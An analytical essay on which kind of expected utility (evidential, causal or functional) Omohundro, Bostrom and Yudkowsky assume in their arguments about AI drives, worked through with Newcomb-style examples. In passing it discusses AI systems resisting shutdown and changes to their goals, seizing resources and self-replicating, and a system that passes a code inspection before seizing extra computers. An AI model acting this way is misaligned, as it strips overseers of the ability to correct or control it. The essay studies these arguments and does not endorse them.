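# Which Kind of Expected Utility the Classic AI Risk Texts Assume

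## What "maximize expected utility" leaves open

Expected utility is the standard measure in economics and philosophy for ranking actions whose results are uncertain. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action. An outcome's utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always takes the action with the highest average.

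Three classic texts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence rely on this account of choice. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improve themselves, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay for the explanatory website Arbital gives a coherence argument that an agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function will accept a needless loss.

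Calling a machine an expected-utility maximizer does not fully specify its behavior. The phrase "if the agent takes the action" can be interpreted in several ways, and machines built on different interpretations will sometimes act differently.

### A formula with a gap

With a for the action and o for an outcome, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. U(o) is the utility of the outcome. The gap is in P(o if a). An agent's beliefs about the world do not yet settle how probable an outcome is on the supposition that the agent does a, because there is more than one way to suppose it. A rule that supplies this number is an action counterfactual, and decision theories differ over which rule is right.

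The different readings of "if" often give the same expected utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is worth 5 in either weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The walker's choice neither affects the weather nor gives any evidence about it, so the chance of rain is 60% on any reading of "if".

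Evidential decision theory weights each outcome o of an action a by the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is the probability that a and o both happen divided by the probability that a happens. The agent asks how probable good outcomes are, given the news that it takes the action. Richard Jeffrey gave this version its standard form. It is attractive because the weights depend only on the agent's probabilities and require no account of what a cause is. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone who is still deliberating should not assign probabilities to her own options, and without those probabilities the ratio is undefined.

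Causal decision theory weights the utility of each outcome o by P(a □→ o), the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. To evaluate an action, the agent imagines changing the action and everything it would influence, while holding the rest of the world fixed.

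The two readings can give different results even for a trivial choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100 in her actual circumstances, she would be poorer. The conditional probability treats her choice as evidence about her circumstances, whereas the causal counterfactual holds them fixed.

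Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a rival to both, supposes that the agent's decision procedure outputs a, rather than that the agent physically performs a. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if one correctly shows 7336, the other cannot correctly show anything else. Similarly, a functional agent who imagines deciding differently also imagines a different result wherever something runs her decision procedure or accurately predicts it. She holds fixed everything that does not depend on the procedure.

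This third reading requires reasoning from mathematical falsehoods, and there is no agreed way to do that. A procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point. Their equations take as given a graph showing which parts of the world depend on the procedure, and they describe inferring such a graph from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

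All three are nonetheless theories of expected-utility maximization. Yudkowsky and Soares write a single formula with an unspecified connective between act and outcome, and present the three theories as competing interpretations of that connective. Evidential and causal decision theory can share a formula that weights outcomes by the probabilities of background states, and differ only in what makes a state independent of the act.

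### Newcomb's problem

The standard example for separating the readings is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take box B alone or take both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, filled the boxes accordingly, and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. If utility is simply money, the payoffs are as follows:

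| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential agent weights each column by its probability given her choice. Taking one box comes to 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. Taking two boxes comes to 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she takes one box.

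A causal agent reasons that nothing she does now can alter the contents of box B. Let p be her probability that the million is there. Taking only box B is worth 1,000,000p to her, and taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 more, whatever p is. If she expects to take both boxes and so puts p at 0.01, she values one box at 10,000 and two at 11,000, takes both, and usually gets $1,000.

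A functional agent treats the prediction as depending on her decision procedure, because the predictor made it by modeling that procedure. Box B is 99% likely to be full if the procedure outputs "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it outputs "two boxes". Her expected payoffs are therefore 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, the same as the evidential agent's, and she takes one box. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her decision changing while an accurate model of it stays the same, though she does not believe that her choice affects the past.

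Philosophers have argued over the right answer to Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* sets out a good argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a trusted friend has seen inside box B and can signal which choice will pay better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent may as well take both without waiting for the signal. On this view, the fact that people who take one box end up richer does not show that they chose well, just as the wealth of people who fly business class does not show that buying a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so any agent who predictably takes one box collects the million. The two sides disagree about whether to hold fixed the contents of the box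 or the reliability of the prediction when they evaluate a decision.

The dispute is about what an ideally rational agent should do. The AI texts are mainly predictions, and Bostrom explicitly sets normative questions aside to ask what different kinds of systems would do. For his purpose, which rule a future machine would follow matters more than who is right about the boxes.

Evidential and functional agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they choose differently in a case from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts how she would respond to a demand for $1,000. He sends her a letter demanding the money only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. He explains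 all this in the letter. An evidential agent pays because, given that the letter has come, paying is proof of a clean house and refusing is proof of an infested one, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses because her choice has no effect on whether the house has termites. A functional agent also refuses, because her decision procedure affects when she gets such letters but not whether the house has termites.

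### Choosing after the fact and choosing in advance

Another division concerns when the agent chooses. In the usual illustration, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

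Suppose she reaches the city. A causal agent refuses to pay because the rescue is already over and paying will bring her nothing. An evidential agent also refuses, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. The evidential agent won the million in Newcomb's problem, where she had not yet seen what was in the box, but she fails here because she already knows that she is safe when she decides whether to pay.

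She would do better to evaluate a policy, meaning a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. If the driver misjudges either kind of agent one time in a hundred, the policy of paying in the city has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990, while the policy of refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Updateless choice means picking the policy that looks best before any observation and keeping to it afterwards. An agent who chooses this way pays, even though by then she could keep the money with no further consequence.

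Functional decision theory recommends paying. In the 2017 formulation, an agent who makes an observation asks what would follow if her procedure gave this or that output in response, including whether she would have made the observation at all. She does not simply add the observation to her beliefs and start again. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects whole policies directly.

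Timing and counterfactual are separate matters, though, and an agent can combine them in different ways. A causal agent who is offered a binding contract to pay while she is still in the desert will sign it, because signing causes the driver to believe her. Defenders of causal decision theory can accept a similar point about Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a causal agent who could rewrite herself would stop reasoning causally about future dilemmas of this kind but continue to do so about any already under way. This matters for the AI texts because the machines that Omohundro and Bostrom describe can modify themselves. Such a machine might refuse to pay, pay, or modify itself in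 advance so that it will pay, and "maximizes expected utility" would describe it in each case.

### How an argument can do without a rule

An incomplete formula can still yield definite predictions because its three readings give the same number in a large class of cases. They agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's action, apart from the agent's own decision procedure, does so because the action causes it. The umbrella case meets this condition, but Newcomb's problem does not, since the contents of box B correlate with a choice that has no effect on them.

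A typical argument about AI drives does not depend on which kind of expected utility the machine maximizes. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because a robot that is off plays no more chess. The argument requires a value for P(more games if it lets itself be switched off). In this simple setting, that probability is close to zero whether we condition on the robot's allowing the shutdown, intervene to make it allow the shutdown, or suppose that its procedure outputs "allow it". Omohundro needs some action counterfactual to reach his conclusion, but he does not need to say which. The same is true of his argument about resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, reasons that most goals take physical and computational resources, that more resources usually allow better outcomes, and that a system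 maximizing expected utility will therefore develop subgoals of acquiring them. This reasoning does not require a verdict on Newcomb's problem as long as the machine acts on a world that neither predicts it nor copies it.

That condition can fail, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Causal agents defect, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, and so they end up with $1,000 each. Evidential and functional agents cooperate and receive $1,000,000 each. Such close twins are rare among humans, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calls Newcomb's original problem science fiction, though it goes on to discuss more realistic relatives.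 They are more likely among software agents, which, as Bostrom remarks, can easily create exact duplicates of themselves. An argument about a lone machine may therefore be sound on every reading of expected utility and still not apply to a machine that has copies, or to one that others can inspect and predict.

### Three hypotheses about the texts

Each of the three texts might relate to the missing rule in one of three ways. It might leave the rule open, describing expected utility in terms that fit every reading but drawing some conclusions that depend on the reading. It might assume causal decision theory without naming it, by taking steps that only a causal agent would take. Or the rule might be irrelevant because the text's conclusions hold on every reading.

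Neutral wording supports the claim that a text leaves open whether it means evidential or causal expected utility, especially if the author defines expected utility without saying how acts bear on probabilities. Reliance on a theorem that holds for both evidential and causal agents also supports it. Silence alone is weak evidence, because an author who assumed the causal reading would also have had no reason to mention it.

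Three kinds of evidence would support the silently causal hypothesis. A text might talk about what an action brings about, define expected utility so that the probabilities of background states stay the same whatever the agent does, or allow exceptions that make sense only if the agent reasons causally. Exceptions of this last kind are hard to identify. Suppose an author writes that an AI might change its goals in order to make a credible commitment, that is, a promise or threat that others have reason to believe it will carry out even to its own disadvantage. The author is then assuming that the AI would otherwise go back on its word. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a causal agent does go back on its word, but so does an evidential agent who chooses after being rescued. Such an exception is therefore evidence against an updateless reading, but it doesn't by itself show that the author has a causal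 agent in mind.

An author's beliefs about decision theory are also only indirect evidence of which kind of expected utility a text assumes. Yudkowsky co-wrote the leading defense of functional decision theory, so he plainly does not regard causal agents as ideal. He could still have written an introductory argument that holds fixed everything the agent's choice does not cause, as causal decision theory does, because that is the simplest way to present a choice among bets.

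Irrelevance requires a different test, which keeps the goal and the environment the same, changes the decision rule, and checks whether the predicted behavior changes. A general proof would settle the question for every environment it covers. A single case in which the behavior changes would refute irrelevance only for that drive in that environment. The hypotheses can also be partly true at the same time. An author may reason causally throughout and still reach a conclusion about self-preservation that an evidential or functional agent would share, so the answer may differ between drives within the same text.

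## How the three texts define expected utility

Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky each explain expected utility differently. Omohundro eventually wrote out a general formula for choosing an action. Bostrom uses ordinary words such as "chances" and "likely", and Yudkowsky builds the idea from examples of trading fruit. Their wording often suggests one reading of "if the agent takes the action" but doesn't rule out the others.

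### Omohundro on goals and effects

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on a rational architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In his AGI-08 talk, a ten-minute version of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro starts with a simpler idea, that an intelligent system tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions that are "most likely to accomplish that goal". This description applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

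This is expected utility in its simplest form. Let every outcome in which the system achieves its goal have a utility of 1, and every other outcome a utility of 0. The general formula then shrinks to

EU(a) = P(goal achieved if a),

and the best action is the one most likely to achieve the goal. The "if" is still there, so the three theories can still disagree. The verb "accomplish" suggests a causal reading, because people do not usually claim to have accomplished something by doing what was merely a sign of it. But this is a phrase from a short talk to computer scientists, and an evidential agent also looks for the action that makes her goal most likely.

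Later in the talk, Omohundro introduces utility functions and the expected utility theorem. He says the theorem shows that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, with some utility function and some subjective probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or else others can exploit it. An exploited agent loses resources and gets nothing in return by its own standards.

Bayes' rule covers how an agent revises its beliefs after an observation, but not how it supposes an action it has not yet taken. An evidential agent treats its own action as one more observation and conditions on it. A causal agent uses Bayes' rule for observations and a separate rule for possible actions. Omohundro's statement fits both. It fits a functional agent less well, since that agent does not simply add each observation to its beliefs and then choose afresh. The statement may still allow for a functional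 agent, though, because the words "as if" describe how the agent behaves, not how it decides.

The most causal phrase in the talk comes from a passage on self-modification. Omohundro says that a system with some ability to "model the future effects of its actions" will realize that its later versions will also want to modify themselves, so it will want to make its present goals very clear to ensure that those later changes serve them. "Effects" is a causal word, but here it describes an ability of the system, not a rule for ranking actions. An evidential chess robot also needs this ability, because it has to model what faster search does to work out how many games it will probably win, given that it installs a faster search algorithm. A functional robot would use the same model. The phrase shows that Omohundro was thinking about ordinary cause and effect when he imagined a machine rewriting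 itself, but we can't infer from it what he would have the machine do when its action is evidence of something it cannot influence.

### The vertical bar in Omohundro's formula

In slides from 2011, Omohundro wrote the idea down as what he called "The Formula for Intelligence!". A mind receives a series of sensations, S1 to SN, and takes a series of actions, A1 to AN. It has a utility function over the sensations and what he labels a prior probability, P(S1, …, SN | A1, …, AN). At each step it takes the action that maximizes

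Σ U(S1, …, SN) × P(S1, …, SN | A1, …, AN),

where the sum runs over everything the mind might sense from then on. Earlier sensations and actions are fixed at what they actually were, and later actions are the ones that the same rule will select.

The vertical bar normally stands for conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conditional probability as a convenient way to interpret the probability of a state if one performs an act. If the bar is read this way, Omohundro's formula describes an evidential agent.

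The slide's use of P(S | A) may simply follow custom, and it is doubtful that its author meant it as a strict commitment to evidential decision theory. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes evidential decision theory as the "accidental result" of writing down expected utility in the most obvious way. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* presents the formula with conditional probability as the one a reader has probably met in a textbook, and adds that nearly everyone agrees it is wrong.

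In the slides, Omohundro also gives the mind no probabilities for its own actions, which it would need to calculate a conditional probability from the ratio that defines it. He starts with the conditional probabilities themselves. In effect, the mind has a table that lists, for each possible series of actions, the probabilities of the sensations that go with it. An engineer might draw up such a table to describe how a device responds to its inputs. That favors the causal reading, and so does Omohundro's remark about modeling effects.

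The formula works equally well with another kind of table, though, and the choice it favors depends on where the table's probabilities come from. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the sensation is the sight of the money at the end. If the table comes from the records of earlier players, the row for taking one box puts 99% on $1,000,000 and the row for taking both puts 99% on $1,000, so the formula favors taking one. If the table comes from a model in which the contents of box B are already fixed, and p is the probability that the million is there, the row for one box puts p on $1,000,000 and the row for both puts p on $1,001,000, so the formula favors taking both. A functional agent's table would match the one from the records in this problem but differ from it in the case of the termite letter.

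Omohundro's slides list four theorems about AI drives: rational systems won't change their utility functions, will resist having them changed, will resist shutdown and will seek more resources. One of the listed assumptions is "mind external to environment". If nothing in the environment can model or copy the mind, its sensations correlate with its actions only because the actions cause them. Every way of filling in the table then gives the same numbers, so the theorems need no particular decision theory.

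The theories agree only if the mind is "external" in a strong sense, meaning that the environment has no information about how the mind decides except what comes from its actions. A mind could be outside its environment and still not meet this condition, because a predictor inside the environment might have studied its source code.

The formula itself seems to assume something similar. Its probabilities cover the whole series of sensations, including those the mind has already had. This does no harm as long as the past was equally probable whatever the mind does now. But suppose that what it has seen so far had a probability of 0.9 given action a and 0.1 given action b, and that a is now certain to lead to an outcome worth 1 and b to an outcome worth 2. The scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for a and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for b, so the mind does a. Subtracting 10 from every utility leaves the mind's preferences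 unchanged, but the scores become 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1 for a and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 for b, so the mind does b.

Changing the zero point of the utility scale should not change anyone's choice, so the formula gives sensible results only if the probability of the past does not depend on the present action. The termite letter breaks this condition, because whether it arrives depends on how the homeowner would respond to it. Omohundro may have shortened the formula just to save space on a slide, but as written it suits a machine whose actions nobody has predicted.

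Omohundro's second formula, in the same slides, is for minds shaped by something else, such as evolution, parents or AI researchers. The shaper selects the mind with the highest expected utility from a class of possible minds, all within some limit on time and memory. Each candidate is a simple machine that changes mental state as sensations arrive and acts according to its current state. Selecting such a mind amounts to selecting a policy before any observation. In this formula the sum runs over every sensation from the first onward, so the problem about the past does not arise.

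This is close to updateless choice. Someone who shaped a mind for Parfit's desert would want it to pay the driver, since minds that refuse usually get left behind. Whether the formula favors paying again depends on how the bar is read. If the probabilities depend on the whole plan, the shaper can take into account that the driver rescues minds that would pay. If they depend only on the actions a mind actually performs, the shaper may miss this, because a mind that never leaves the desert never gets to pay or refuse. Omohundro does not say which he intends. Between them, his two formulas allow for a machine that chooses afresh at every step and for one that follows a plan somebody else chose in advance.

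His assumption about external minds is also hard to reconcile with his conclusions. In the 2007 abstract he says the drive for self-preservation promotes replication and game-theoretic modeling. According to the slides, a chess robot will want to replicate because more copies play more chess. Once the copies exist, each robot shares its environment with machines that reason as it does, like the psychological twins, so the assumption no longer holds in the strong sense the theorems require.

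### Bostrom's "increase the chances"

Bostrom states his thesis without a formula. He calls an instrumental value convergent if, across many different final goals and circumstances, attaining it "would increase the chances" that the agent achieves its goal. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

An action can "increase the chances" of something in an evidential or a causal sense, and Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats often carry, makes people enjoy petting cats more. In an experiment, 20% of the people who pet a cute kitten have the infection, compared with 10% of those who don't. The kitten is certain to be free of the parasite. Petting it still increases the chances of being infected in the evidential sense, because learning that someone petted it should raise our estimate of the probability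 that they are infected, but not in the causal sense, because petting this kitten can't infect anyone. An evidential agent might therefore avoid petting the kitten, whereas a causal agent would pet it.

Bostrom's phrase has the same two senses. Let R mean that an agent gets some resource, and G that its goal is realized. In the evidential sense, P(G | R) is greater than P(G | not R). In the causal sense, G would be more probable if the agent got the resource than if it did not.

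The evidential version of the claim could be true of an AI system when the causal version is false. Suppose that careful developers tend to build systems that succeed and also tend to give them large budgets. A large budget is then evidence that the system will achieve its goal, even if the last part of the money buys nothing useful. Only the evidential version would be true of that last part. The difference disappears, however, if the system already knows how careful its developers were, because it then learns nothing new about them from its budget. Bostrom mainly has a superintelligence in mind, which would presumably know a lot about its origins.

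Bostrom's arguments for the particular instrumental values are causal, since each describes how an agent's actions help to bring about its goal. An agent that still exists in the future can act to make its goal more probable. Better technology turns the same inputs into more valuable outputs. Extra resources can go into faster computers, backup systems and defenses. Bostrom also describes intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a means is normally something that helps to produce an end. An evidential agent would accept all of these arguments too, because an action that helps to cause a goal is usually also evidence that the goal will be achieved.

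Bostrom's paper uses two kinds of "if". Philosophers often introduce them with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, which Yudkowsky also uses. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful unless a second gunman was waiting. Evidential decision theory goes with the first kind of sentence and causal decision theory with the second. Bostrom's thesis has the "would" of the second kind, but his conclusion uses the first kind to describe an agent that expects more decimals of pi "if it destroys the human species" than if it goes on cooperating. English speakers switch between the two all the time when they talk about the future, so neither sentence is good evidence of a deliberate choice.

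Bostrom also argues in the thesis that because *attaining* certain things would help an agent, agents are likely to *pursue* them. That inference is normally safe, but an agent chooses whether to seek resources, not whether it ends up with them. If an inspector read the code of each new system and deleted any that would seize extra computers, extra computers would still help any system that had them. A causal system that had already passed the inspection would see no reason not to seize them. A functional system might leave them alone, because it would take into account that the inspector's verdict depended on its decision procedure. Bostrom's phrase "increase the chances" applies to attaining the computers, so it does not settle whether a system should seize them.

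Bostrom uses the term "expected utility" in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and correct any mistake it finds. Each check is worth less than the one before, but he argues that the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. He doesn't say how the probabilities depend on the action, but that makes no difference in this case. Starting a check is not evidence that the paperclips are good or bad, so the check has value only because it might lead to a correction, and all three agents would value that equally.

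In another footnote, Bostrom gives a definition for which the decision theory does matter. He explains that formal models measure the value of information as the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. It follows, he says, that information never has negative value. But he warns that these models make idealizations that often fail, including the assumption that other agents cannot see into the agent.

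A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on that condition. Each agent looks into box B before choosing. The predictor, still 99% accurate, now puts in the million only if she expects the agent to take box B alone on finding it full. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because the agent already knows it is there. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves the box empty. The average winnings in dollars are as follows.

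| Agent | Without looking | After looking | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | −979,000 |
| Causal | 11,000 | 11,000 | 0 |
| Functional | 990,000 | 990,010 | 10 |

The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks. The functional agent leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees a full box. If the predictor has made a mistake and the box is empty, she can safely take both boxes, which adds $10 to her average. Looking into the box thus has three different values, although Bostrom's definition does not mention decision theories. His warning about transparency covers this case, so the example does not show that he made an error, but it does show that a standard definition can seem complete when it leaves out the action counterfactual.

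Bostrom knew of the dispute. In a footnote on why agents might change their goals, he adds a reason that applies to evidential decision theorists. He presents it as an extra factor for such agents, which suggests that he meant the rest of the paper to cover other types too. His thesis is also about a wide range of situations, not all of them. He notes that strategic considerations complicate matters for a superintelligence that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, and that it might be living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. The simulator might well be able to predict it. A few situations in which causal and evidential agents pursue different things would therefore not refute the thesis as he states it.

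### Yudkowsky's fruit

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an introduction for readers who wonder why anybody should use expected utility. Yudkowsky begins with trades whose results are certain. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. If her trades had followed consistent relative prices, which Yudkowsky calls utilities, she could not have lost fruit in this way.

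He then adds a coin. An apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, paying an orange for heads and three plums for tails. By these prices the offer is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75,

and keeping the apple is worth 1, so one should accept.

Every decision theory gives 1.75 here because the coin is like the weather in the umbrella case. Accepting the offer doesn't affect how the coin lands or give any hint about it, and the coin doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. The probabilities hardly matter, since both the orange and the three plums are worth more than the apple.

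The theories disagree if we change the story to match Newcomb's problem. Suppose a trader gives the agent a sealed bag whatever the agent chooses, and asks whether she will give up her apple. The trader, who predicts people with 99% accuracy, put three oranges in the bag if she expected the agent to give up the apple, and otherwise left it empty. For an evidential or functional agent, giving up the apple is worth 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, and keeping it is worth 1 + 0.01 × 6 = 1.06. A causal agent keeps the apple, because the bag is already sealed and she will be one apple better off whatever it contains. The relative values of apples and oranges don't settle this disagreement.

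The altered story also makes the essay's main idea, the dominated strategy, harder to apply. Yudkowsky calls a strategy dominated if "there exists some other strategy that does strictly better", so applying the term requires knowing how the other strategy would have turned out. Nobody disputes that Alice would have had 8 apples if she had not traded. But theorists disagree about an agent who gives up her apple to the predicting trader and finds three oranges in the bag. A causal theorist will say that if she had refused, she would have had both the oranges and the apple, so she has thrown away an apple. A functional theorist will say that she would most likely have had the apple and an empty bag. They cannot agree on whether her loss was needless until they agree on what would have happened if she had refused.

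The essay derives a rule for conditional probability but leaves open whether an agent should use it to decide what to do, so the rule does not by itself support the evidential reading. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prices three tickets on two events, Q and R. The first costs $0.60 and pays $1 if Q happens. The second applies only if Q happens, in which case it costs $0.70 and pays $1 if R happens. The third pays $1 if both happen. Its price should be 0.60 × 0.70, or $0.42, since at any other price an opponent could combine the tickets so that the person loses money for certain. If Q were the event "I accept the trade", the price of the second ticket would be the weight that an evidential agent gives to R. But Yudkowsky treats Q and R simply as events that may or may not happen.

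Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why the definition can stay neutral. Robert, a hospital administrator, accepts every project that saves lives for less than $500,000 each and rejects every project that costs more than $600,000 per life. No projects fall in between. An observer can say that Robert values a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, because either figure fits all his decisions. Yudkowsky's argument concerns Robert's outward behavior and doesn't establish whether he has a number in his head. Similarly, someone who watched an agent trade fruit and bet on coins could describe her as following evidential, causal or functional decision theory. Only an unusual choice, like the one with the sealed bag, would show which description was right. When Yudkowsky applies expected utility to advanced machines, he asks how they might look to us "by default and barring special cases".

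### The pointer to the "controversial counterfactual"

Yudkowsky tells his readers that his essay leaves something out. In the suggestions for further reading at the end, the entry for decision theory is "The controversial counterfactual at the heart of the expected utility formula," so it would be hard to argue that he silently assumed the causal answer.

Arbital files the essay under a short page, *Expected utility formalism*, which makes the same point more fully. It defines expected utility as the combination of a utility function and a probability distribution that relates actions to their consequences. The form of this distribution is a key issue, and it is "usually held to be a counterfactual probability distribution". The page also links to an entry on agents with the comment that anyone who is not "some kind of expected utility agent" is going in circles, which suggests that there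 is more than one kind.

The word "counterfactual" narrows the options a little. Arbital's introduction for computer scientists contrasts counterfactual conditioning with evidential conditioning. If the short page uses the word the same way, it describes a majority that rejects the evidential reading. The word fits causal decision theory, the usual alternative, but it also fits functional decision theory, which asks what would be the case if a decision were different. By writing "usually held", the page reports what most people think without endorsing it.

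Yudkowsky's reading list places this dispute and the arguments about AI under separate headings. Under agents and AI, he recommends pages on the orthogonality of goals and capabilities and on the instrumental strategies that capable agents tend to converge on. The controversial counterfactual appears under decision theory, so a reader could go straight from the fruit trades to instrumental convergence without encountering it. This arrangement would make sense if Yudkowsky believed that the convergent strategies do not depend on how the dispute is resolved, but he may only have been sorting links by subject.

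## The exceptions the texts allow, and what they presuppose

Omohundro and Bostrom each list circumstances in which a machine would give up its goals, which implies that they expect it to keep them otherwise. This is only indirect evidence of how their machines make decisions, since neither wrote his list to explain that. Yudkowsky's essay has no comparable list because it is about consistent choices, not agents that rewrite themselves.

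### Omohundro's three exceptions

Omohundro argues that an agent has reason to preserve its goals, because the best way to maximize a utility function is to keep maximizing that function rather than another. He imagines a book-loving agent that meets a malicious arsonist who would give it the goal of burning books. The agent judges this change by its current goals and refuses, because the change would make it work against them.

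He then gives three circumstances in which this is "not quite true". All three arise because a utility function is physically stored, so it takes up space and others may be able to read it.

One exception is a utility function that refers to itself. If an agent's utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function equals zero, it does best by overwriting that function with zero. Omohundro calls this function obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. An agent may also delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if the function takes up a lot of memory. The last exception, which Omohundro credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, concerns conflict. An agent adds a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution sets back its other goals. It then shows the new function to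 its opponent, who now has reason to believe its threats.

In the self-reference and storage exceptions, the agent benefits directly from overwriting or trimming its utility function. Causal, evidential and functional agents would all do this, so these exceptions don't show which decision theory the texts assume. The retribution exception is more informative because adding retribution to the utility function helps only if it changes what someone else expects the agent to do later.

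### Why a threat needs a new goal

Suppose an attack would lower the agent's utility by 100, and revenge would lower it by another 10 but hurt the attacker enough to make him regret the attack. Once he has attacked, neither a causal nor an evidential agent takes revenge, just as neither pays the driver in Parfit's desert once it has reached safety. An attacker who understands this has no reason to fear revenge from either.

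Both agents can solve the problem by changing their goals beforehand. If the agent comes to value retribution at more than 10, it will prefer revenge once someone attacks it, and an attacker who can see this will stay away. The change serves the agent's original goals because it prevents the attack and spares the agent the loss that revenge would bring. The change causes the attacker to back off and is also evidence that he will, so causal and evidential agents both approve of it.

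An updateless agent does not need to value retribution to retaliate. If the attacker can predict its policy, the agent loses nothing with a policy of retaliating but loses 100 with a policy of letting attacks pass. It therefore chooses to retaliate, and does so even if the attacker makes a mistake and attacks anyway.

This works only if the attacker can tell how the agent makes decisions. If he can read its utility function but wrongly assumes that it chooses act by act, he sees that it would rather not lose another 10, and he attacks. An updateless agent facing such an opponent would also have reason to change its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) quotes a fuller version of the exception from Omohundro's 2008 paper, which says that the opponent must believe what the agent reveals. In the quoted passage, the opponent observes the utility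 function. The passage does not cover an opponent who inspects the decision procedure instead.

The retribution exception is evidence that Omohundro's normal machine is not updateless, or at least that its opponents can't see that it is. Like other credible commitments, the exception doesn't show that the machine uses causal decision theory in particular.

In this exception, Omohundro expects the machine to edit its utility function. A machine that can rewrite itself could instead leave its goals alone and install a rule to retaliate when attacked, or replace its whole decision procedure. Editing the utility function fits his picture of a rational agent, which always maximizes expected utility and differs from other rational agents only in its utilities and probabilities.

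### From odd cases to ordinary bargains

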